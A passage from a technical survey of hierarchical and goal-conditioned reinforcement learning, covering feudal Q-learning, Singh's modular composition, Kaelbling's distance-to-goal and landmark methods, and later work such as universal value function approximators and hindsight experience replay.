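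*Planning Simple Trajectories* also mentions a possibility that would have made the design much more powerful. A working chain of programs could become a single program with its own name, and then serve as one leg of a longer chain. C would have to learn to produce the whole detour when given the pair (s₀, g), and E would have to learn that C can now do it. Neither paper reports trying this.

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Schmidhuber, describes the 1991 and 1992 work as gradient-based "subgoal discovery". The label fits in one sense, since nobody gave S a list of places to choose from. Any state that S could output was a possible subgoal, and the choice was calculated. But S could only discover places that linked trips C could already make. In the 1991 paper's terms, deciding which skills C should have belongs to the dividing problem.

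### Gradient search through learned models in 2026

Researchers still use gradients to search for intermediate states, now with far larger networks, and still run into local minima. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) plan with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, as the eye's M did. They adjust a whole sequence of intermediate states and actions at once. Each error term compares the model's prediction from one state with the next state in the sequence, so both neighbours affect how an intermediate state is adjusted, just as the legs on either side affect a subgoal. But these states are only one time step apart, and no lower policy carries out the legs.

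With plain gradient descent, the row of states sometimes settled on a straight line through a barrier. When the states came from camera images, the search could also exploit a flaw in the model by changing a state almost imperceptibly, so that the model predicted reaching the goal in a single step, even from far away.

S has the same weakness in principle, because it learns to output whatever makes E predict success, whether or not the prediction is right. In the unit square, S had little opportunity to exploit wrong predictions because E had only four inputs, and a million examples are enough to cover every combination of about 32 values for each. An image has thousands of inputs, and no amount of experience can cover their combinations in that way.

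Psenka and colleagues add random noise to the intermediate states, which can move them out of a local minimum. To guard against the flaws in the model, they block the part of the gradient that passes through the model's state inputs and keep the part that passes through the actions. They also prove that if an error measure ignores the gradient through the states, its minima can't all be plans that are possible under the model. Their program therefore periodically runs the whole plan through the model and corrects the actions with the full gradient. On long tasks, the method raised the success rate by up to 10% over existing planners, in less than half the computing time.

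The noise would be easy to add to Schmidhuber's design, but blocking the gradient through the states would leave the subgoal generator S with no training signal. The evaluator E receives two states and no action, so the gradient can reach S only through those states.

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the search through an evaluator. It argues that a higher controller which picks subgoals by optimising a learned value function inherits that function's errors, whose effect grows with the distance to the goal. It instead trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, and uses it to generate subgoals that fit both the recorded trips and the desired goal. A subgoal in the middle of a wall is therefore unlikely, since no recorded trip went there, but the method depends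 on recordings that pass through useful places.

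## Feudal reinforcement learning, 1992

In Schmidhuber's experiments with the subgoal generator, the lower level either had a teacher or had nothing to learn. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) describes a hierarchy in which every level learns from reward. In return, the higher levels lose the free choice of subgoals. They can send only five commands, and the designer decides in advance what counts as carrying out each one.

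The name refers to a feudal lord, who has absolute power over the people below him but has to satisfy the lord above. Managers in the program set tasks for sub-managers and reward or punish them, and a super-manager does the same to each manager. A manager is only a table of Q values with a rule for choosing from it, so "obey" and "punish" are names for steps in a calculation.

### A manager for each region

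The agent has to find a goal in a maze of squares, and at first it doesn't know where the goal is. The program divides the maze into quarters, then divides each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares. An 8-by-8 maze has four quarters, 16 blocks of four squares and 64 single squares. Each region larger than a single square has a manager, so there are 21 managers, including one for the whole maze.

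Four of the commands are north, south, east and west. "South" means the agent should enter the neighbouring region of the same size to the south, through any square. The fifth command, written *, means the agent should look for the goal inside its current region. A hierarchy needs *, unlike a flat learner, because at some point the agent must stop moving between large regions and search one of them. The manager of the whole maze always works under *, since there is nowhere else to go. Managers of the smallest blocks can only choose compass moves, because there is nothing to search inside a single square.

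Each manager keeps a table Q(x, c, u), where x is the part of its region that the agent is in, c is the command from above and u is the command the manager sends down. That u becomes c in the table of the manager one level down. The command c is part of the state, like the goal g in the goal-conditioned table Q(s, a, g). The values represent path lengths, and each manager chooses u at random, favouring commands with better values.

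A manager in the middle of the hierarchy has a table of 100 entries, because it distinguishes four parts of its region, can receive five commands and can send five. For a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the managers' tables have 28,900 entries in total, while a flat learner needs only 4,096. So if the hierarchy learns faster, the reason can't be that it has fewer entries to learn.

### One command in a small maze

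A maze of 4 by 4 squares can show how a command works. Its columns are a to d from west to east, and its rows are 1 to 4 from north to south. The north-west quarter is a1, b1, a2 and b2. A top manager directs four quarter managers, which choose the agent's moves. The agent starts at a1, and the goal is at a3, two steps south. The top manager has learned nothing yet and sends the wrong command, "east".

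1. The north-west manager looks up its entries for square a1 under the command "east" and moves the agent to b1. The agent is still in the same quarter, so the command stays in force.
2. The manager looks up b1 under "east" and moves the agent to c1, which belongs to the north-east quarter. The command has now ended, and the north-west manager receives its reward.
3. The top manager updates its entry for sending "east" from the north-west quarter. It then chooses a command for the north-east manager.

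The agent is now four steps from the goal instead of two, but the north-west manager still gets its reward because it obeyed the command. Under this rule, which Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its command, whether or not doing so helps with the manager's own task. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that in a strict feudal system, only the top manager receives the reward from the environment.

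Suppose that the north-west manager instead moves the agent south twice under the same command, and so reaches the goal at a3. The top manager has achieved its own task, but the north-west manager gets no reward because the command was "east". The top manager also leaves its entry for "east" unchanged. The four possible outcomes look like this:

| Command | Where the agent goes | Goal reached? | Reward for the north-west manager? | Does the top manager update its entry? |
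|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | c1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| East | a3 | Yes | No | No |
| South | a3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South | c1 | No | No | No |

A reward in the second row would spoil both managers' tables, though withholding it may seem unfair. The north-west manager would learn to go south when told "east", so it would fail when the goal later moved to the north-east quarter. The top manager would learn that "east" leads to the goal, although an obedient sub-manager would take the agent away from it. Dayan and Hinton write that super-managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers".

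In a maze with more levels, a manager updates its table only if every level below it did as commanded, so the hierarchy at first learns from the bottom up. A block manager can become good at leaving its block to the north long before the agent first finds the goal. Once the lower managers are reliable, the upper ones learn quickly because they have only a few regions to tell apart, and their choices then direct the levels below.

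Sub-managers learn what commands mean from rewards. For the north-west manager, "east" is at first only a label for one part of its table, and it acquires a meaning as the manager learns which moves are rewarded under that command. The designer still determines this meaning by writing the reward rule.

A command ends when the agent leaves the region. Some commands are impossible, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region, so Dayan and Hinton also require a time limit.

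### What each level can see

The second principle is information hiding. A manager observes the maze only in as much detail as it needs for its own choices. In the small maze, the top manager observes which quarter the agent is in, but not which square the agent is in or which moves the quarter manager chose. Information is also hidden from lower levels. In an 8 by 8 maze, a block manager receives a command from its quarter manager, but not the command that the top manager gave the quarter manager.

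A manager needs information on whether its sub-manager succeeded and how many steps the attempt took. Without the step count, it could not choose the faster of two commands that both work.

Information hiding keeps the tables manageable. If every block manager also knew the commands two levels up, its table would have up to five times as many entries, and each further level would multiply that by five again. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager with this knowledge could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if the managers at every level knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original maze, and the hierarchy would have no purpose.

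### The 32 by 32 maze

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a barrier. They tracked the average number of steps to the goal, over all starting squares, for up to 500 training iterations. Then they moved the goal and measured how both systems performed.

The feudal system was slower at first because many low-level moves did not carry out the command, so the upper levels learned nothing from them. The system also had to learn which commands were impossible and where not to use *. Later, it learned the way to the goal much faster than the flat system. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, because once the upper levels favour one part of the maze, they can send the agent straight there without searching every region on the way. Tests on mazes of several sizes suggested that the feudal system needs fewer iterations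 to overtake the flat one when the task is more complex.

The pattern was similar after the goal moved. The top levels were slow to stop directing the search to the old location, but the lower levels could still navigate the maze. A flat Q-learner's table describes only the way to one goal, whereas the feudal system had also learned moves between regions off the route to the old goal, which helped it find a new one. It did this without a map of the maze or a model that predicts the result of each move.

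Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters. Better settings might have helped either system, and they don't say how many times they repeated the training. The flat learner was also a fairly weak baseline, since it changed only one entry per step. The results support the general pattern of a slow start followed by faster learning, but not a precise estimate of the gain.

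In an 8 by 8 maze with a U-shaped barrier, the moves the system learned were generally correct except on one side of the barrier. At one square, it tended to go north although going south was better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the way they had divided the space.

### Where the hierarchy gets in the way

The first limitation is that a person has to choose the regions, and therefore the possible subgoals, before the system can learn which command to send. Dayan and Hinton call the division into quarters fairly arbitrary, but it depends on knowing which squares are next to each other. If a region consisted of squares scattered across the maze, "go south" would mean little and the system would perform badly. Tasks without an obvious layout, such as a game of cards, offer no such basis for choosing regions.

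Dayan and Hinton briefly suggest a way to reduce this dependence, but do not test it. Managers could record the state changes they have experienced and use them as goals for their sub-managers. Nobody would have to define north or south, as long as the managers gave out rewards consistently.

The second limitation is that each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every command its manager may send, even the useless ones. In the 4 by 4 maze, the four quarter managers can receive 16 compass commands between them. Half of these point off the edge of the map, and many of the others are never part of a sensible route to the current goal. Dayan and Hinton therefore recommend the design mainly for environments where the task can change, because skills that are useless now may become useful later.

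Dayan and Hinton consider a third limitation more serious, which is that the manager's view of the maze may leave out the detail that determines what happens next. Suppose a wall runs down the middle of the small maze's south-east quarter, between columns c and d, and the goal is at d3. The agent is at c2, in the north-east quarter, and could reach the goal in two steps by going east to d2 and then south.

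The top manager correctly sends "south". But the north-east manager has no information about where the goal is, and its shortest way to obey is to step straight down to c3, which is on the wrong side of the wall. The top manager's only information is that the agent is in the south-east quarter, so it sends *, and the search fails. If it sends the agent back north and then south again, an obedient sub-manager will take the same step to c3. No series of compass commands from c2 will bring the agent to the goal, because the top manager has no command for "south, but through column d". A badly trained sub-manager would sometimes go through d2 by accident.

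The manager's problem is no longer Markovian, because the manager's state doesn't contain everything that affects what happens next. For example, "south-east quarter" covers both a square from which the search can succeed and one from which it can't. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a Markovian problem, and Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that violating this assumption can make a task insoluble.

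They hoped to combine their design with a system by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to smaller regions. Moore's *The Parti-Game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-Spaces* (1993) presented an algorithm that maintains its own division of the space as a decision tree, so that it avoids exploring or planning everywhere in the same detail.

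### Earlier hierarchies, and Singh's choice among policies

Dayan and Hinton credit the idea of setting tasks for a lower level to Hinton's 1987 technical report *Connectionist Learning Procedures* and Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which introduced Q-learning. They don't describe either system or explain what their own system adds.

They describe J. W. Jameson's work in more detail. In 1992 he independently built two systems, each with two levels, that learned to balance an upright pole. In one of them, the higher level learned from the external reward and sent commands at a slow pace, such as a path for the lower level to follow. The lower level's reward depended on its squared distance from that path, so it learned to follow the path whether or not the path was good. This is close to reward hiding, though with a continuous command instead of a choice of five.

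In Jameson's other system, both levels received the same reward from the world. The lower level also had to make its prediction of future reward depend noticeably on what the higher level sent. Without a requirement like this, a lower level that earns the outside reward directly could learn to ignore its commands. Both systems kept the pole up for long periods, so these results don't show which kind of reward is better.

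A manager could also direct the level below by choosing among several sub-managers, but Dayan and Hinton deliberately left this out. In their maze, exactly one sub-manager is available at any moment. They cite Singh's *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks* (1992) as the opposite case. Singh's system has several small Q-learners, called modules, and a gate that picks one of them at each step. The command goes to the gate and to a separate component that adds a correction to the chosen module's value. The modules receive only the state and the action, with no information about the task.

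Singh tested the system in a room of 8 by 8 squares with obstacles and three marked places, A, B and C. There were three simple tasks, such as "visit A", and three composite ones, such as "visit A and then C". The command was six digits with a single 1, so it did not indicate that one task was part of another. Each step carried a small penalty, and the agent received a reward only at the end of the whole task. The gate also received three digits recording which places the agent had already reached.

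The modules compete. After each step, the program adjusts every module, but it adjusts the one whose value was closest to the new estimate the most. A module that happens to be slightly better at "visit A" therefore improves at it further, and the gate learns to pick it for that task. The same module can serve inside a composite task because of a relation that Singh proved for tasks of this kind:

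Q(x, a during part T of task C) = Q(x, a for T alone) + K

The correction K depends on the composite task and on which part of it the agent is doing, but not on the position x or the action a. Adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change which action is best. The system therefore only has to learn one extra number for each part of a composite task, and can reuse everything else.

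Singh compared this with a learner that had a separate module for each task. On the three simple tasks alone, the separate modules learned faster, because the gate took about 100 trials to assign a module to each task. With all six tasks together, the separate modules again did better at first, but they took much longer to learn the composite tasks, which require long sequences of moves. Singh's system, with only three modules, started slowly and then learned all six tasks rapidly. The feudal maze experiment showed a similar pattern.

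In another experiment, the system first practised "visit C" for 1,000 trials. Singh then froze the module that had learned this task, added an untrained one and switched to the task "visit B and then C". The new module learned to go to B, although "visit B" had never been a task and reaching B earned no reward. Without the freeze, the first module partly forgot the way to C before the gate had learned how to divide the task, and learning took longer.

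This comes closer than the feudal maze to finding a subgoal, since nobody told the system to stop at B on the way to C. However, the task required a visit to B, and the extra digits recorded whether that visit had happened. The system had to discover how to divide the task, but its input already included the places that mattered.

Ahilan and Dayan (2019) returned to a manager with several workers in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the workers are separate agents that act at the same time, and the designer chooses as manager an agent that can observe what matters for the whole task.

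### Does learning on both levels settle down?

The 1992 paper contains no proof that the tables converge, and the proof for ordinary Q-learning doesn't cover them. That proof assumes that the probabilities of an action's outcomes stay fixed, but the results of a manager's command change as the sub-manager learns, a problem called non-stationarity.

Recent proofs start from a two-level hierarchy, described as the simplest case in *Feudal Q-learning*, a section of a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, a 2023 paper by Carvalho, Melo and Santos, proves that a small change in the lower level's policy makes only a small change in where a command leads and how much reward it brings. If the lower policy converges, the upper level's problem therefore converges too, and Q-learning on the upper level converges with probability 1. The same argument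 extends to any number of levels. But the theorem assumes that the lower policy converges and that each command ends after a random number of steps instead of on arrival in a new region.

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that both levels converge together. In their version, each command lasts a fixed number of steps. The main condition is that the upper level's step size shrinks faster than the lower level's, so that the ratio of the upper to the lower goes to zero. The upper level then barely changes while the lower level learns, and the upper level learns with a lower policy that has nearly finished adapting. The values also stay bounded throughout learning.

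In a simulated maze with several rooms, their system reached the same reward as flat Q-learning. A larger step size for the upper level made learning faster up to a point, but one that was too large kept the system from finding the best policy. The paper doesn't compare the two-level system's speed with a flat learner's, so it can't confirm the advantage that Dayan and Hinton reported.

Manenti and Iannelli also moved the goal to another room. A system trained on the old goal needed about 6,800 episodes to adapt, 21% fewer than the roughly 8,600 needed by an untrained one. This agrees with the 1992 result that lower-level skills carry over when the goal changes. The gain is modest, though, given that the trained system had already practised for 5,000 episodes.

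In another of their tests, the system learned faster when the lower level received a share of the outside reward on top of the reward for reaching its commanded goal, which is evidence against strict reward hiding. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) had already made the same choice in a neural network design. In the maze with the wall, such a share would give the north-east manager a reason to prefer the exit through d2. But it would also reward a sub-manager that reaches the maze's goal by disobeying, so the size of the share matters.

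In both proofs, the upper level sees the complete state, including the exact square, so neither covers the limitation that worried Dayan and Hinton most, the problem of the wall inside a quarter. Convergence also doesn't guarantee the best possible result, because the upper level only finds the best commands for the lower policy it has. A flat learner may still find a better route.

In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the number of episodes needed by an algorithm that learns both levels at the same time. For tasks with a goal and little reward along the way, this limit is smaller than the one for the corresponding flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, such as rooms. With four rooms, it is about a quarter as large, ignoring logarithmic terms.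 Either algorithm may need fewer episodes in practice than its limit.

The saving depends on all rooms working the same way, so that a step in one room also provides information about the others. Dayan and Hinton's managers can't benefit from this because each has its own table. If one manager learns to leave its block to the north, the manager of an identical block next door still has to learn this separately.

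The proof also requires that all the best ways of carrying out a command lead to the same place, or to the same distribution over places if the outcome is random. Otherwise, the lower level could learn its task perfectly and the upper level still couldn't predict where the agent would end up. The command "go south" can break this condition when a region has two equally short ways out. In Jonsson and colleagues' four-room maze example, each command instead names a particular exit.

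## Kaelbling's distance-to-goal tables and landmarks, 1993

Leslie Kaelbling used exact places as commands, whereas managers in the feudal maze could give only the four compass directions and "search here". *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented a method called DG learning, short for "distance to goal", for tasks whose goal keeps changing, such as those of a delivery robot that gets a new address after each delivery. DG learning has only one level. Her second paper of that year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, added a higher level that chooses places to aim for.

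### A table of distances

The agent keeps a table DG(s, a, g). Each entry estimates how many steps the agent will need to get from state s to goal g if it takes action a first and the best actions after that. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the correct entries are

DG*(s, a, g) = 0 if s = g, and otherwise 1 + Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) min_b DG*(s′, b, g)

The agent doesn't need to know T. After each step it moves one entry towards a new estimate, which is the step just taken plus the shortest estimated distance from the new state:

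DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [ 1 + min_b DG(s′, b, g) ]

To reach g, the agent mostly takes the action with the lowest entry. There is no reward or discount factor, since a shorter route has fewer steps. Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1 would produce the same numbers with a minus sign. Kaelbling conjectured that DG learning converges under conditions like those for Q-learning, but she had no proof.

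A step has the same result whatever the goal, so the program can apply this rule to every goal g after each step. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, shows the effect. Every entry started at 10, and α is 1. The agent has tried every step many times except the step right from cell 2, so its best estimates from cell 3 are already correct. It now takes the missing step for the first time, on its way to cell 5:

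| Goal | Best estimate from cell 3 | Entry for "right" in cell 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

One step has corrected four entries, though the agent was pursuing only goal 5. Even the entry for goal 1 is useful. Stepping left from cell 2 has an entry of 1 for that goal, so an agent in cell 2 that later gets the command "1" will step left.

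Kaelbling points out that the extra updates help only after the goal changes. Each step requires an update for every state in the world, and she suggests updating only some of the goals if this takes too long.

### A tenth of the data

With all-goals updating, Kaelbling reports, DG learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning to learn to reach changing goals. Ashar (1994), in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a master's project with the same title as Kaelbling's paper, repeated the comparison on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The Q-learner also received the goal as an input, so its table was as large as the DG table, but it updated only the goal it was pursuing. These are the average numbers of goals reached per step, over ten runs:

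| Task | Q-learning | DG learning | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| Changing goals | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.104 |

When the goal kept changing, the Q-learner took about 187 steps per goal and the DG learner about 14. With a fixed goal, the difference was not significant, although Kaelbling described DG learning as somewhat better there too.

Counting steps instead of rewards therefore made little difference, and nearly all of the gain must come from updating every goal. A Q-learner could also update every goal, since *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) notes that Q-learning lets one choose any goal for a step after observing it.

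### Landmarks and the routes between them

The full table takes up a lot of space, and the agent needs a lot of experience to fill it. Kaelbling's hierarchical version, HDG, keeps detailed distances only for nearby places.

The designer first picks some states as landmarks. A list NL(s) gives the landmark nearest to each state s, and all states with the same nearest landmark form a region. Two landmarks are neighbours if their regions touch. The system then keeps two tables:

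- DG(s, a, g) works as before, but g can only be a state in the same region as s or the landmark of a neighbouring region.
- Γ(l₁, l₂, l₃) is the length of the shortest route from landmark l₁ to landmark l₃ that goes first to l₂, a neighbour of l₁.

The second table follows from the first. If D(l₁, l₂) is the lowest DG entry for getting from l₁ to l₂, then

Γ(l₁, l₂, l₃) = D(l₁, l₂) + min_l Γ(l₂, l, l₃)

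where l runs over the neighbours of l₂. The program recomputes Γ from time to time with a version of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. At every step, it then chooses an action as follows:

1. It looks up NL(s) and NL(g), the landmarks nearest to the agent and to the goal.
2. If they are the same, the agent takes the action with the lowest DG(s, a, g).
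3. If they differ, the program finds the neighbouring landmark l with the lowest Γ(NL(s), l, NL(g)), and the agent takes the action with the lowest DG(s, a, l).

A higher controller chooses the landmark l and gives it to the lower policy as a command. Neither level receives a reward. The lower level learns distances, and the higher level uses them to calculate routes. This also reduces the problem of non-stationarity, because the higher controller has no experience that could go out of date. Its routes are based on the distances at the last recomputation. Kaelbling advises recomputing often at the start of a run, when the DG values change quickly.

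### Aiming for a landmark without reaching it

Ashar gives an example on a grid whose squares are numbered from 0 to 99, row by row from the top. The agent starts at square 70, and the goal is square 76 in the same row. The landmark nearest the start is 50, the one nearest the goal is 77, and the best route between them goes through landmark 55. The agent therefore heads up and to the right, towards 55. At square 63 it enters a new region, where the best landmark to aim for is 77, so it turns towards 77 without reaching 55. Once in the goal's region, it heads for square 76. The trip takes at least two more steps than going straight along the row.

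The program chooses a command at every step, but the choice depends only on which regions the agent and the goal are in, so the command normally stays the same until the agent enters another region.

This suits a world in which actions often go wrong. In Kaelbling's test, an action led to the intended square with a probability of 0.2, and to each of the four squares around it with the same probability. On average the agent still moved one square in the intended direction, but it could not count on landing on any given square. If it had to stand on each landmark before going on, it would need at least five steps on average to reach one, even from the next square, because no action has more than a one in five chance of landing there. With HDG, the agent has to land on an exact square only for the final goal.

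A slip also does little harm. If the first move in Ashar's example takes the agent down to square 80 instead of up to 60, the best landmark becomes 93, and the agent heads there. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, another section of the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, compares the method to navigating a harbour.

Kaelbling contrasted HDG with feudal learning, in which a lower level keeps control until its command ends, an arrangement now called call-and-return. She argued that after a slip, the lower level may be doing something entirely inappropriate. The contrast seems smaller than she suggests, because a feudal command also ends when the agent leaves its region in any direction. Slips would probably harm a feudal system's learning more than its control. A feudal manager learns nothing from a command that its sub-manager failed to carry out, so frequent slips would waste much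 of its experience, while every step in HDG improves the DG table. Neither Kaelbling nor Ashar ran a feudal system in a world with slips.

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* credits Kaelbling as the first to show that a system can learn values for a hierarchical policy and then do better by not following the hierarchy strictly. In one trip on her grid, the best route through the landmarks takes 18 steps, while the shortest path takes 10. The agent avoids part of the extra steps by turning towards the next landmark as soon as it crosses a border. The options framework of 1999 includes a general theorem about this kind of interruption.

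Cutting corners doesn't remove all the detours. Kaelbling mapped the squares where HDG's choice differed from the best one for a goal in the middle of the bottom row. One of these squares was directly above the goal but in a different region, so an agent there headed for the landmark of the goal's region instead of the goal itself.

### Storage and computing time

The saving is easiest to see in a large world. Take one with 10,000 states, 4 actions and 100 landmarks, in which each region has 100 states and each landmark has 6 neighbours:

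| What the system stores | DG | HDG |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from each state | 10,000 × 4 × 10,000 = 400,000,000 | 10,000 × 4 × (100 + 6) = 4,240,000 |
| Routes between landmarks | none | 6 × 100 × 100 = 60,000 |
| Nearest landmarks and neighbours | none | 10,000 + 600 = 10,600 |
| Total | 400,000,000 | 4,310,600 |

HDG needs about 1% of the storage. All-goals updating is also much cheaper, because each step involves 106 goals instead of 10,000.

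More landmarks would save even more space, up to a point. With about 320 of them, the regions shrink to about 31 states each and the total falls to about 2.1 million entries. But the work of recomputing the routes grows with the cube of the number of landmarks, from around 6 million operations with 100 landmarks to 200 million with 320. Kaelbling suggested solving this by adding further levels, in which some landmarks serve as landmarks for the others.

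In a small world, HDG only modestly reduces the number of stored values. For Kaelbling's grid of 100 squares and 12 landmarks, Dietterich counts 6,070 values for HDG and 40,000 for a flat Q-learner that takes the goal as an input.

### Early gains and later losses

Kaelbling compared HDG with DG learning on that grid. As soon as the agent reached its goal, the program picked a new one at random. Over 10 runs of 20,000 steps each, HDG reached more goals early on, but DG learning did better in the end. HDG also took less than a third of the computing time.

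Kaelbling gives two reasons for the weaker final performance. The landmarks restrict the routes, and the system experiments by choosing both landmarks and actions partly at random. This experimentation helps at first but adds steps once there is little left to learn.

Ashar's repeats only partly agree. The table gives goals reached per step, averaged over the whole run:

| Grid | Landmarks | Steps per run | DG | HDG |
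|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 10 | 30,000 | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| 20 by 20 | 20 | 30,000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 30 by 30 | 30 | 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 30 by 30, fewer slips | 30 | 500,000 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

On the smallest grid, Ashar did not find the early lead that Kaelbling reported for HDG, as DG learning was ahead throughout. HDG did lead early on the 20 by 20 grid and in the shorter run on the 30 by 30 grid, where DG learning caught up later. DG learning did better in the longer run on the 30 by 30 grid, but half of all actions in that test led to the intended square, so the two runs on that grid are not directly comparable. Each test was also run only once. The results suggest that landmarks help an agent when the world is large compared with its experience, but hurt its performance once it has had enough practice to fill the full table.

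HDG's advantage in computing time depends on how often the program recomputes the routes. Kaelbling recomputed them every 1,000 steps. Ashar recomputed them every 100 steps, and HDG then took 168 seconds on the 20 by 20 grid, compared with 77 for DG learning. To reduce the time, Ashar corrected a few entries of Γ whenever the agent crossed from one region into another. This cut it to 17 seconds, with only slightly worse performance on that grid.

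### Where the landmarks come from

Kaelbling's main experiment used landmarks placed by hand. She also tried randomly generated landmark networks and found that the results did not vary much. This favors the method, but the test grid was open, and almost any even spread of points works in an open grid. The landmarks there are a way to store approximate distances in less space, and they don't mark anything special about the world.

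The regions matter more in a world with walls, because two squares on either side of a wall may look close but be many steps apart. Drawing useful regions requires much of the knowledge the agent is supposed to learn, which Kaelbling called a bootstrapping problem. She proposed revising the regions as the distances improve. She also passed on a suggestion from Christopher Watkins to delete landmarks the system rarely chooses and add new ones in more useful places.

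Ashar carried out the first proposal. At regular intervals, the program compared each state's estimated distances to its own landmark and the neighbouring ones, then assigned the state to the region of the closest landmark. The test used a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 10 fixed landmarks. When the initial regions were the ones that would have been correct without the walls, the program redrew them well, and the agent reached 0.056 goals per step. With random initial regions, the agent reached only 0.030 goals per step, and the regions were still changing after 30,000 steps.

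Another version ran DG learning alongside HDG and used its distances to draw the regions. This version stores the full table again, so it loses the saving in space. It found nearly ideal regions in a similar grid, yet the agent reached fewer than half as many goals as with the method that used less space. This surprised Ashar, who suspected the learning rate, which had already fallen by the time the regions were good.

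In both versions, the landmarks stayed where they were. Ashar suggested, but did not implement, a way of moving them based on Kohonen maps, in which a set of points gradually spreads out to match the data. Each visit to a state would pull the nearest landmark, and to some extent its neighbours, towards that state. This would have moved landmarks to places where the agent spends a lot of time, which are not necessarily good places to aim for.

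*Multi-Value-Functions* (Moore, Baird and Kaelbling, 1999) presents a later planning method that generates its hierarchy automatically. In a world with N states, it prepares for all N possible goals with far less than N times the work of preparing for one. Lane and Kaelbling (2001) note in *Toward Hierachical Decomposition for Planning in Uncertain Environments* that HDG assumes every step carries the same penalty and doesn't pass reward information between regions. They add that the 1999 method relaxes some of these restrictions but still can't handle trade-offs between goals, such as those a robot faces when it has several parcels to deliver.

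### From a table to a network, 2015

A table of distances has no entry for a place the agent has never visited, and it can't cover goals such as camera images because there are far too many to list. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with V(s, g; θ), a network with weights θ that estimates the value of state s for an agent trying to reach goal g.

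One of Schaul and colleagues' training methods starts from observed values, arranged in a grid with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then fits a short list of numbers to each state and each goal, so that combining a state's list with a goal's list reproduces the observed value. With 10,000 states and 10,000 goals, the grid has 100 million values, but lists of 20 numbers would need only 400,000. This works if the values follow regular patterns, as distances usually do. Schaul and colleagues also trained such networks directly from rewards, and showed that the networks can generalise to new goals.

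Schmidhuber's evaluator E was an earlier function of this kind, but on each trip it learned only about that trip's goal. A universal value function approximator can learn about many goals from each step. Matthews and colleagues describe the original proposal as updating as many randomly chosen goals as time allows.

### Learning from goals reached by accident, 2017

Randomly chosen goals are often uninformative when the agent receives a reward only for success. If a robot arm has to push a block to point A and the block stops at point B, the attempt gets no reward, and it would have got none for most other goals either. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this by choosing goals that the agent had reached. The program stores the attempt again as if B had been the goal and recalculates the reward, so the attempt counts as a success.

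*ACDER* (2020) lists four ways to choose the substitute goals: use the last state of the attempt, states the agent reached later in the same attempt, any states from that attempt, or random states from all of training. Using later states from the same attempt worked best, with four or eight substitute goals for each step.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide, or pick up and place objects. They compared training with and without relabelling and found that relabelling was crucial to learning these tasks. The trained policy also worked on a physical robot. Hierarchical actor-critic, a later design with several levels of networks, uses relabelling at each level.

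Hindsight experience replay updates only a few goals, chosen so that at least one was achieved, whereas Kaelbling's method updated every goal. It also assumes more about the task. Matthews and colleagues explain that success must be all or nothing, and that the program must be able to work out from a state which single goal that state fulfils.

### Goal-conditioned learning now

Relabelling with goals from later in the same attempt is still the usual method when the reward is simply success or failure. Most systems update one goal or a few at a time, typically with a form of goal-conditioned Q-learning. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives Q-learning, the deep Q-network (DQN) and a recent simplified version called PQN as examples. It also defines a goal more broadly than Kaelbling did, as any function that assigns rewards to states, so "wash up the dishes" is a goal even though many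 different states of the kitchen would satisfy it.

Contrastive reinforcement learning instead trains the network to distinguish states the agent reached later from random states. Each later state serves as one success and the random states as many failures, so the network learns about many goals at once.

All-goals updating fell out of favour because an ordinary network has to run once for every goal. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, explored updating many goals instead of all of them, partly as preparation for a single main task. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) removed the goal from the network's input and added a separate output for each pair of action and goal, so a single pass produces all the values needed for the update.

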